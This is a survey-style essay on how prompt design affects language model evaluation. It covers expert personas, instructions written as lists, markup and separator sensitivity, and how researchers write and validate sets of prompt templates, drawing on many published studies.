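When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role from the wrong field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question (42%), usually citing a lack of expertise. If the model would otherwise be right 70% of the time (an invented figure) and the scorer counts a declined answer as wrong, its score would drop to about 40%, even though its knowledge of physics is unchanged.

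An evaluator can separate a persona's effect on refusals from its effect on accuracy by reporting the share of declined answers alongside accuracy on the rest. Pooling all the answered trials can mislead, because the model may decline hard questions more often, which makes the remaining trials easier. With 25 trials per question, it is better to compute accuracy over the answered trials for each question, then average over the questions. Every question then has the same weight, except those the model always declines, which drop out of the average.

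A persona can also make a model more likely to choose a particular answer. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The test cases were 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or a similar, briefer attack, and 201 routine cases. With an emergency physician or nurse persona, accuracy rose by up to about 20 points on the emergency cases and fell by about 10 points on the routine ones.

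The same personas made the models choose "emergency" more often, by as much as 21 points in one model. A model that always chose "emergency" would presumably do very well on suspected strokes and badly on routine complaints. Some or all of the change in accuracy could therefore come from a lower threshold for sending people to hospital rather than a change in medical skill. Combining the two sets of cases mostly hid the effect because the gains and losses cancelled out.

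### What a persona ought to change

Whether a toddler persona's low score counts as a failure depends on what the persona is for. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, set out three requirements, which they call desiderata, and a measure for each:

- **Expertise advantage:** an expert persona should do at least as well as no persona. The measure is the expert's accuracy minus the accuracy with no persona.
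- **Robustness:** irrelevant details such as a name shouldn't affect accuracy. The measure is the same difference for the worst-performing irrelevant persona, and it should be zero.
- **Fidelity:** relevant details such as education should affect accuracy in the expected direction. The measure is Kendall's τ, which compares the expected ranking of personas with the observed one.

Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six education levels make 15 pairs. If 12 are in the expected order and 3 are reversed, τ is 9/15, or 0.6.

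The researchers tested nine open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at temperature 0. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. Some expert personas, such as "an expert in biology", were fixed for a whole task. Another model wrote the others for each question, at three levels of detail. For a question about Minoan civilisation, these might be an expert in history, in ancient history and in Minoan civilisation.

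Expert personas had a positive or non-significant effect on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. This range overstates the benefit because it includes tasks where the persona had no significant effect. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with no significant losses from question-specific experts and gains on 37% of tasks at the middle level of detail. With the most specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B lost accuracy on 22% of tasks and gained accuracy on half as many.

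The results were much worse for robustness to irrelevant personas, which were twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") and six favourite colours. These personas significantly affected between 14% and 59% of tasks, sometimes lowering performance by almost 30 points. A favourite colour is irrelevant to a mathematics problem, so no one can defend these changes as the model following its instructions.

Taking the worst of several personas exaggerates the problem, though. If the six colours made no real difference, and each had an independent 2.5% chance of showing a significant loss by accident, at least one would show such a loss on about 14% of tasks, unless the test allowed for the number of colours. The study's lowest figure, for colours on Qwen2.5-3B, is also 14%, so it may be due to chance alone, but chance alone can't explain the 59% for colours on Llama-3.1-70B. A separate regression, which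 didn't pick out the worst cases, also found that irrelevant personas lowered accuracy on average.

Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having it answer first without a persona and then revise, improved robustness in the models with at least 70 billion parameters but made the smaller models worse.

Results on fidelity were mixed. The largest Llama and Gemma models usually scored higher when the persona had more education, as expected, while the Qwen models mostly showed no significant pattern. Across all the models, raising the persona's education by one level increased scores by 0.7 points, and moving its expertise one step closer to the question's field increased them by only 0.2.

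### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that a general expert persona usually does little for accuracy. The fixed experts in *Principled Personas* most resemble those in the Wharton study, and their average effect was positive but not significant. Both studies also found that a persona that implies limited knowledge can lower a score. Basil and colleagues, in the Wharton study, present this as a reason to avoid such personas, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues count it as fidelity to the persona. The Wharton reading is useful to an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, but someone who wants a model to simulate a school pupil should expect the score to fall.

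In *Principled Personas*, expert personas written for each question significantly improved accuracy on average at the two more specialised levels. The Wharton study found no comparable gain, but it didn't test personas this specific. Such personas contain information that "physics expert" doesn't.

An expert persona can contain hints or instructions for the task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a model write personas and showed it examples first. One example is for a problem that gives the increase in a pizza's diameter and area and asks for the original area. Its persona is "an expert in computing the area of a circle", which hints at the method. Another example is for a task where the model must answer from a passage even when the passage is false. Its most specialised expert applies information from the text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction. Expertise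 helped, or at least didn't hurt, every model on that task.

The gain could come entirely from the hint, not the role. A control would put the same information in the template without a persona, such as "This problem is about the area of a circle." If this prompt worked equally well, the result would fit Basil and colleagues' advice to write better task instructions instead of assigning roles.

Differences in the models could also matter. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used older open-weight models, which may have more room for improvement than the commercial models in the Wharton study. That study did not test name or colour personas, so it does not show whether commercial models have the same weakness.

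### Knowledge tests and judged quality

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, propose that a persona's effect on an ability depends on the stage of training that produced it. On their account, a model first learns facts from large amounts of text, and later learns tone, format and refusal when it is trained to follow instructions. A persona is itself an instruction, so it should strengthen the behaviours learned later, but it may interfere with recalling facts. The researchers offer this interference as a possible explanation for the loss of accuracy and don't test it directly.

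In their main illustration, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a one-line expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They measured quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks in eight categories, in which an LLM judge scored responses from 1 to 10. Long personas raised scores in five categories, including information extraction (+0.65) and science (+0.60), and lowered the coding score by 0.65.

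The results for all five models in their main comparison support only half of the paper's title.

| Model | Judged quality, no persona | Judged quality, matched expert | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 50.5% |
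| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 34.4% |

MMLU accuracy fell in every model, while judged quality rose in only two, and Mistral-7B got worse in all eight categories. Most of the category gains are uncertain because each category has only ten tasks and the reported margins of error are often around half a point. The more consistent improvement was in refusals of harmful requests, for which the researchers used a "safety monitor" persona. For Qwen2.5-7B, the matched expert did no better on judged quality than the average of all twelve personas in the study, which was 7.61.

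The MMLU losses also need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four option letters, as in the original MMLU procedure. With a persona, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that had lost access to its knowledge should score near 25%, the rate for guessing, so a score below that looks more like a strong preference for certain letters. For these questions, the researchers used a description of a helpful assistant instead of an expert persona.

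PRISM, a method built from these findings, is designed to keep the gains without the losses. A model writes questions suited to each persona, answers them with and without the persona, and compares the two answers in both orders. If the persona's answer wins both times, it becomes training data for an adapter, a small set of extra weights. A second component, the gate, learns when to switch the adapter on.

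With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B's judged quality rose to 7.76 and its MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. The gate used the adapter on only about 6% of MMLU questions, so PRISM protects accuracy mainly by leaving the persona out. Five of the six models in the wider investigation have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much a persona would lower the accuracy of a current frontier model.

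### Open-ended tasks

Multiple-choice tests are poorly suited to measuring the main benefit of a persona, which is to specify what kind of answer the user wants. Asking for feedback on an essay "like a professor" tells the model which standards to apply and how much detail to give. A request for "feedback" alone leaves both open. A multiple-choice question has one correct letter, so there is nothing for the persona to specify.

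Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini under four conditions: no role, a general expert, a role chosen from 38 by text similarity, and a role that a second model chose from a similarity-based shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The overall average was almost the same with no role (4.390) as with the role the second model chose (4.382).

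The shortlisted role raised expertise depth from 3.638 to 3.923 and safety from 4.693 to 4.809, but it lowered clarity from 4.896 to 4.550. The ranking therefore depends on which qualities are averaged. When clarity is left out, the average is 4.286 with the role and 4.217 without it.

The type of question also mattered. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, the shortlisted role scored 4.403 and no role scored 4.376. On requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates bring down inflation, the shortlisted role scored 4.319 and no role scored 4.435. The advantage on advice is very small, and the role responses were longer, which LLM judges tend to reward. However, some human evidence also favors using a role for advice. In the study by Abdullahi and colleagues, three clinicians compared responses to risky medical questions without knowing which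 persona had produced them, and preferred the medical persona in 77.5% of the judgments they made with at least 50% confidence.

The strongest evidence for personas comes from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They took real conversations in which a user had assigned a role, wrote a version of each request without the role, and added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as an exact number of sentences. An LLM judge assessed the content against a checklist written without access to the role, and ordinary software checked the constraints. The table shows five of the eight models.

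| Model | Expert depth, no persona (1–5) | Expert depth, persona | Constraints met, no persona | Constraints met, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

In one case, a user wanted code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the response described a generic prediction pipeline. With "as a data scientist" added to the prompt, the response dealt with the shortage of positive cases in the data and included a warning that the fluids normally given for sepsis can endanger patients with brain injuries. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

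The average gain in depth remained after a correction for length and with a different judge. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Personas also led to more unsupported specifics, such as invented statistics, but not after Ji and colleagues adjusted for length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth and became worse at producing complete, usable documents, so the benefit depends on the model even for open-ended work.

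All eight models met fewer constraints with a persona, by 17 to 30 points, and length didn't explain the loss. This is a surprisingly large effect for a short phrase. The scores with a persona were also all between 52% and 60%, even for models as different as Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-5.4. This narrow range could mean that some constraints were harder to satisfy in the persona versions of the requests, largely regardless of the model. If the loss is real, a persona could make a response more expert and still lower its score on any benchmark that requires an exact format.

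## List instructions and prompt layout

A list instruction can put the list in the requirements or in the answer. Here are the same requirements as a sentence and as a list:

```
Describe this kettle in at most 80 words, mention the price and
end with a question.
```

```
Describe this kettle. Follow these rules:
1. Use at most 80 words.
2. Mention the price.
3. End with a question.
```

And here is a request for one answer, followed by a request for five:

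```
Suggest a name for a bakery.
```

```
Suggest five names for a bakery, one per line.
```

The two kettle prompts specify the same description. The numbers mark where each requirement begins and set the order, which might make the model less likely to skip one. They could also lead the model to reply in list form, since models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. The two bakery prompts specify different outputs. In the list, the model writes each name with the earlier ones in its context, so the fifth name depends on the first four.

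### Requirements written as a list

*Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 did badly with long paragraphs containing several requirements. The paper proposed five ways to rewrite instructions, including "itemizing", which turns a description into a bulleted list. On 12 language tasks, the rewritten instructions raised the scores of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 by an average of 14% with solved examples in the prompt and 17% without.

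Those averages cover all five techniques, one of which splits a task into separate steps. Itemizing also changes more than the layout, because it turns prohibitions into positive statements. "Don't create questions which are not answerable from the paragraph" becomes an instruction to create answerable questions. To find out whether the bullets themselves help, an evaluator would need to write the negative and positive wordings each as a paragraph and as a list, then compare the four templates.

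*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) came closer to testing layout alone. Each prompt asked for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt, such as an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs. The rest required or banned particular words. The rules came in four layouts: Markdown (a notation that marks headings and bullets with ordinary characters), the same lines without the markup, continuous prose, and a table. Software checked every rule. The table below shows how often an essay followed all of its rules, averaged over the layouts.

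| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

A model can follow most of the rules and still write almost no perfect essays, because small risks of error compound across rules. If a model followed each rule with an independent probability p of 0.95, fewer than 2% of its essays would be perfect at 80 rules. But p also seems to fall as the list grows. Sonnet 5's result at 10 rules implies a p of about 0.994, which would make about 60% of its essays perfect at 80 rules. None of its 160 essays at 80 rules was perfect, which suggests a p below about 0.95. The rules may interfere with one another, since every required word uses up part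 of the word limit.

Layout made little difference for most models. The closest available comparison between a paragraph and a list is prose versus plain lines. At 80 rules, the share of rules followed differed by at most 1.1 points between these two layouts for four of the five models. For the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share was 10.7 points lower with prose than with plain lines, and 15.0 points lower with a table. Many of its failed responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. Adding Markdown symbols to the plain lines gave no consistent benefit, and at 160 rules it lowered Qwen 35B's share by 4.8 points.

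The position of the rules often mattered more than their layout. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An evaluator who rewrites a paragraph as a list and also moves it to the system prompt could easily mistake an effect of the move for an effect of the list.

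Eliav also reviews two 2025 studies of long instruction lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models up to 500 rules and found that the strongest models' performance held steady up to some number of rules, then declined more sharply. Harada and colleagues gave models up to ten instructions and related the chance of following all of them to the chance of following each one. Neither study varied the layout. Almost all of Eliav's rules were about single words, so there is still little evidence on requirements that depend on each other, such as "mention the price unless the kettle is on sale". Splitting a sentence like that into bullets could hide the connection.

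### The same content in different markup

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares the same prompts written in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. YAML and JSON both represent structured data, YAML with labels and indentation and JSON with braces and quotation marks. Each prompt contained a persona, instructions, examples, a rule about the output and the question. The table shows the best and worst formats for three of the four models on MMLU, the programming problems in HumanEval, and translating Java code into C#.

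| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 (32k) | GPT-4 Turbo preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | JSON 59.7%, Markdown 50.0% | Markdown 81.3%, JSON 77.8% | Markdown 81.2%, JSON 73.9% |
| HumanEval | JSON 59.8%, plain text 40.2% | Plain text 76.2%, JSON 22.0% | Markdown 86.6%, plain text 82.9% |
| Java to C# | JSON 78.4%, plain text 66.5% | Markdown 74.2%, plain text 67.2% | Markdown 77.0%, plain text 68.2% |

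In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-3.5's best format on MMLU was the worst one for both GPT-4 models, so no format was best in general. Their abstract mentions variation of up to 40% on code translation, but the largest gap for GPT-3.5 in the detailed results is 11.9 points, or 18% relative. They conclude that larger models are more robust. That fits GPT-4 Turbo better than GPT-4 (32k), which has the largest gap in the study, 54 points on HumanEval.

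GPT-4 probably scored so much lower with the JSON prompt because its replies were in a form that the test software couldn't run, not because it lost most of its programming ability. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It varied the output format requested in prompts, collected 140,000 responses from four models, and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software could read the answer.

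He and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 gave identical answers to MMLU questions under Markdown and JSON prompts only 16% of the time. Random guesses among four options would agree 25% of the time, so the measure presumably also counts differences in how the model wrote its answer. Because the markup applied to the whole prompt, including the persona and the examples, the study doesn't isolate the effect of a bulleted list of requirements.

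*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to test 61 prompts on ten models that accept images or video as well as text. Four of the prompts give the same instructions in different layouts: a plain paragraph, Markdown with bullets, YAML and JSON. The eight open-weight models did worse with structured prompts than with a one-line request for the option letter, and the paper advises against complex formatting for such models. But the prompts behind that advice include the plain paragraph. Both the paragraph and the bulleted version contain extra sentences, such as an instruction to read the question carefully, so the added text could explain the lower scores as easily as the layout could.

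GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost no accuracy with structured prompts. Telling them to act as a careless student reduced their accuracy by about half from the baseline, and positive personas did not improve it. Text-only tests of personas show the same pattern.

The layout of the material a question refers to can also affect results. In a second experiment, Eliav generated facts about thousands of fictional places, guilds and creatures, and asked models to find particular facts. Up to about 64,000 tokens, results were almost perfect with every layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts in plain lines and between 82% and 87% in the other layouts. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern at 512,000 tokens, finding 87% in plain lines and 67% in either Markdown or prose. In three-quarters of its errors with Markdown, the model said it had insufficient information, so it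 did better with plain lines partly because it refused less often.

Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, rewrote 15 open-ended questions in nine styles, one of which changed the layout with lists, bullets or different punctuation. GPT-4.1 answered every version, then rated from 0 to 5 how close each answer was in meaning to its answer to the original question. The layout style averaged 3.44, chain-of-thought 3.50 and personas 3.67. These scores are hard to interpret without a rating for a second answer to the unchanged question, because that rating might also be well below 5. Sotic and Kamps acknowledge that using the same model to answer and judge adds to the uncertainty.

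They also closely read the answers to one question, which asked for a ranking of six values, including safety, equality and individual freedom. The original wording produced a ranking with a reason for each value, while the layout version produced a bare list with a different value at the top. This is a single case, but it shows how layout could affect the content of an answer, because a model that writes only a list has no written reasons in its context when it generates the next entry.

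### Asking for several answers

When a template asks for k answers in one reply, the probability of the whole list is

P(a₁, …, aₖ | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₖ | x, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁).

When the same prompt x is sent in k separate requests, each answer a is drawn from the same distribution P(a | x), and earlier answers don't make later repeats less likely. Suppose a model asked for one bakery name replies "Golden Crust" 70% of the time. Five separate requests would produce about 2.5 different names on average, even if no other name were repeated. A single request for five names should produce five different ones, because repeating a name would break the instruction.

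Some of the extra variety therefore comes from the request itself. If the model returns the same five names every time it is asked for a list, fifty lists contain no more different names than one list does. A fairer test would count the different names in ten lists of five and in fifty separate requests for one name, all at the same temperature.

In verbalized sampling, the user also asks the model to state the probability of each answer in the list. The user can then choose one answer at random according to those probabilities. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they can differ from the token probabilities that the software uses to generate its output, so an evaluator who wants to know how often a model would give an answer still has to sample the model repeatedly.

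When a question has one correct answer, the effect of asking for a list depends on how the evaluator scores it. If the prompt asks for five different answers, at most one can be correct, so average accuracy over the entries can't exceed 20%. Marking the list correct if any entry is correct gives the model five chances. Scoring only the first entry comes closest to an ordinary evaluation, although asking for five answers could still change which one the model puts first.

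A prompt in *Promptception* that asks for two lines of reasoning, a comparison and then a choice was among the worst for open-weight models. However, the prompt has two alternative endings, and open-weight models seem to have received the one that tells them to respond only with the letter. A model that follows this instruction can't write out either line of reasoning, so the low scores are poor evidence against asking for several solutions.

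### Separators, spaces and capital letters

Much of the concern about layout comes from experiments on much smaller details, with models that are now several generations old. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a tool that rewrites a few-shot template without changing its words. It treats a template as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage" and a slot for text, and varies the characters around them.

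| Part of the template | Examples of the variations |
|---|---|
| Capitals in a label | Passage, PASSAGE, passage |
| Between a label and its text | Colon, hyphen, line break |
| Between two fields | Space, line break, semicolon and line break |
| Numbering of options | A, 1, I |
| Marks around an option's number | A), A., [A] |

The tool applies each change throughout the prompt. If the options become I and II, the instruction and the solved examples also refer to I and II. The tool also excludes unnatural combinations, such as a line break after every label when the fields share a line.

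FormatSpread estimates the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. Testing hundreds of formats on every item would take many evaluations, so FormatSpread tests the promising formats on more items. To find the best format, it keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy with a margin of uncertainty, draws a random value from each estimate, tests the format with the highest draw on another batch of items, and updates that format's estimate. After using half of its evaluations, it switches to looking for the worst format. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within 4 points.

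Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with one or five solved examples in the prompt. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Across 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because adding formats never narrows a spread and may widen it.

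The most striking example came from a task that involved classifying a passage by type of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% when the labels read "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing among the four answers would have scored about 25%, so the colons probably pushed the model toward particular wrong answers, as a persona seemed to do to Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. When the researchers scored the model's generated text instead of the probabilities of the options, the version with colons did better, by 61.2% to 33.2%.

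The two features with the most individual influence in FormatSpread were the numbering of options, which is its closest feature to a list instruction, and the separator after a label. On a task with two options, changing their numbers from I and II to 1 and 2 raised accuracy from 20.1% to 52.2%. But good formats didn't transfer well between models. A format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

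*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) later reported similar effects, with shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between few-shot examples. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for reducing this sensitivity on eight open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 tasks and ten formats per task.

Batch calibration did best. It averages each option's log-probability over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from the option's score on each question. If a format makes option A more probable on every question, A's average will be high, and subtracting it leaves the part of the score that depends on the question. This significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all eight. However, when the researchers made one answer correct for 90% of the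 items, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's, because it had subtracted a justified preference for that answer.

Averaging an option's probability over several formats reduced the spread between formats in four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could spoil the average. Extra training on varied formats raised accuracy a great deal but reduced the spread in only one model. Choosing the most probable option instead of generating text also reduced the variation between formats (twice the standard deviation), from 32 points to 3 for Gemma 2 9B.

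Larger models were much less sensitive to prompt format. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 19.0 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The two larger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues reduced the larger models' average spreads to 2.8 and 1.8 points by asking each question in several formats and taking the most common answer. A majority vote doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, and one bad format distorts it less than it would distort an average.

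## How researchers write and check sets of templates

FormatSpread can vary a template's layout automatically, but rewording is harder to automate. A person or a model has to write each new wording, and a reader then has to check that the request is still the same. The choice of writer also affects which wordings are included, because each source tends to leave out some of the ways people phrase things.

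### Templates written to test a hypothesis

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates by hand, in five categories, to find out whether models use the meaning of an instruction. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one statement (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise).

| Category | What the template adds to the two statements | Example |
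|---|---|---|
| Instructive | A description of the task | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | A related task | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | An unrelated task | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A sentence that describes no task | A remark about boiling bonito flakes |
| Null | Nothing | |

To keep other differences out of the comparison, Webson and Pavlick used "yes" and "no" as the answers throughout, put the premise first, and controlled for punctuation and for whether the template was a question. They wrote all the templates before the evaluation, so they couldn't revise one because it did badly. They also checked that the misleading templates would mislead. In a sample of 30 pairs, the hypothesis followed from the premise in 17 but paraphrased it in only one. A model that followed a template about paraphrase would therefore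 do no better than chance on inference.

After training on the same small sets of examples, models did as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. GPT-3, which saw the examples in its prompt, showed the same pattern. A template's meaning still had some effect, since every model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one of the misleading kinds. But only T0++, a model trained on a large collection of instructions, distinguished all the categories of template, and only when it had no examples.

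These models are now very old, but the result shows that a template can describe the wrong task and still score well. The easiest check, looking at the score, is therefore not enough, and someone has to read the template.

Writing templates by category gives researchers the most control over what varies. But the researchers may share habits, such as a preference for formal questions, and may never think of wordings that other people would use.

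### Instructions from 36 writers

For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) recruited 36 graduate students who worked on language processing. They gave each student a description of a task, its input and output format, some examples and a sample instruction. They then asked the student to write the instruction they would use with an instruction-tuned model and no solved examples, followed by a few-shot version. The students wrote 319 instructions without seeing each other's. The main tests used 160 of them, with 20 for MMLU and 10 for each of 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of language tasks.

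The students worked independently, but they shared a field and had all seen a sample. Even so, their instructions varied in more than wording. Among the 20 for MMLU, one tells the model to act as a domain expert, two ask for an explanation, and three forbid anything besides the answer. The spread of scores over this set therefore reflects changes in both wording and technique. The requests for an explanation could not work as chain-of-thought, because Sun and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options, as in the original MMLU procedure.

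They compared the students' instructions with ones that the models had seen in training. According to the paper's text, accuracy fell by more than five points on average with the new instructions, but in the detailed results the five models lost between 2.2 and 5.6 points, with a mean of 3.8. On MMLU, the change ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.2. Results also varied more from one new instruction to another. On BIG-bench question answering, the standard deviation for Flan-T5-11B rose from 1.8 points to 8.5.

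The loss may be due partly to how specific the instructions were, and not only to their unfamiliarity. The training instructions suited any task of the same type, while most of the students' instructions described a specific task. The loss was small on MMLU, for which the students wrote general instructions. Sun and colleagues explain this by showing that the students' MMLU instructions were closer to the training instructions in the model's internal representations, but the generality of the instructions could also explain it.

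In a further test, they gave Flan-T5-11B several kinds of instruction for seven BIG-bench tasks.

| Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seen in training, from the most similar task | 60.5% |
| Seen in training, from an unsuitable task | 57.4% |
| New, written by the students | 56.8% |
| New, written by the task's designer | 56.4% |
| Nonsense | 39.3% |
| Most similar training instruction, negated | 30.0% |

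In Sun and colleagues' study, wrong but familiar instructions seem to have done about as well as correct new ones written by students, which is surprising. The paper emphasises that the familiar instructions did better, but they led by only 0.6 points and did worse on three of the seven tasks. The model wasn't ignoring its instructions, since negating one halved its accuracy.

A score from a template the model saw in training may overstate how well the model handles other phrasings of the request. Newly written templates avoid this problem, but templates copied from public collections may not. *FineInstructions* (2026), for example, describes about 18 million instruction templates that researchers built specifically for training models. Many of these templates were derived from real questions and chats.

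### Paraphrases from a model

Paying people for hundreds of wordings is expensive, so many researchers have a model write them. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, started from the original instruction for each of 25 tasks and used GPT-3.5 Turbo in three ways:

- It rephrased the original instruction.
- It described the task first and then wrote instructions from its description.
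- It did the work in three separate calls, first describing the task, then writing an instruction with the help of example inputs and outputs, and finally turning the result into a template.

A member of the team read every paraphrase. On LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, 2,186 of 2,429 were valid (90%). On BIG-bench Hard, a set of more difficult tasks, 2,209 of 2,615 were valid (84%). Of the methods used to write the paraphrases, describing the task first gave the highest share of valid ones on LMENTRY (96%) and the lowest on BIG-bench Hard (81%).

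A second annotator judged 375 of the paraphrases and agreed with the first on 95.3% of those for LMENTRY and 91.6% of those for BIG-bench Hard. These figures look better than they are, because two people who each approve most of what they see will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p as the observed agreement and e as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

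Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mizrahi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.774 for LMENTRY and 0.491 for BIG-bench Hard. The second figure implies that chance alone would produce agreement of about 83%, and that the annotators' actual agreement was only about halfway between that level and 100%.

Removing the invalid paraphrases barely changed how the models ranked, and Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that manual checking may be unnecessary. Their conclusion is reasonable when each task has more than a hundred paraphrases, because a few bad ones hardly affect the average. But when each technique has only three wordings, one bad wording counts for a third of the technique's score.

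Later studies give the paraphrasing model stricter instructions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), researchers told OpenAI's o3 to add no new information and to keep the permitted answer labels, then reviewed its output by hand. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether each pair of prompts required the same task. The prompts were very close in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.93 on an automatic measure, but shared few words. They also differed in whether they assigned a role and in how they specified the output. Because prompts that require the same task can use different techniques, a study that compares techniques has to check both the task and the techniques.

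Model paraphrases also tend to standardise language. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, argue that paraphrases from an unconstrained model differ in distribution from real users' language. Some requests may also be lost because the model refuses to paraphrase them. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the model refused 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, usually because of explicit content. That is too few to affect a general benchmark, but a test of how models handle harmful requests could lose many of its most important cases.

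People can write an initial set of templates and have models expand it. For *From Answers to Questions* (2025), a benchmark on writing school exercises, experienced teachers wrote about 40 instructions. Several models then rewrote these in other styles and wrote new ones by imitating them. The resulting set reflects the teachers' understanding of the task, but it is still likely to miss requests that none of them thought of.

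### Wording from real use

For *PromptSet*, Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024) searched public Python code for calls to popular language model libraries and extracted 61,448 different prompts written by software developers. They estimate that about one in eight contains a typo. A third begin or end with stray spaces or line breaks, which can make a model perform worse, according to OpenAI's documentation. Researchers would normally fix these flaws, so the templates in a study are probably cleaner than those in working software.

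Real prompts are poorly suited to controlled comparisons because any two usually differ in task, length, format and technique all at once, and they come without reference answers. The collection by Pister and colleagues is also incomplete. It covers only public Python code, and when they rechecked 200 files in which their software had found no prompts, 36 contained some. Such a collection is more useful for identifying common features, which researchers can then add to otherwise controlled templates, for example by ending some of them with a line break.

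Chataigner and colleagues took this kind of approach, but they worked from published studies of language because privacy limits access to user data. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrite questions with different prepositions, with synonyms, in the active or passive voice, in a formal style, or in African American English. They reworded only the items, but the same method would work on templates.

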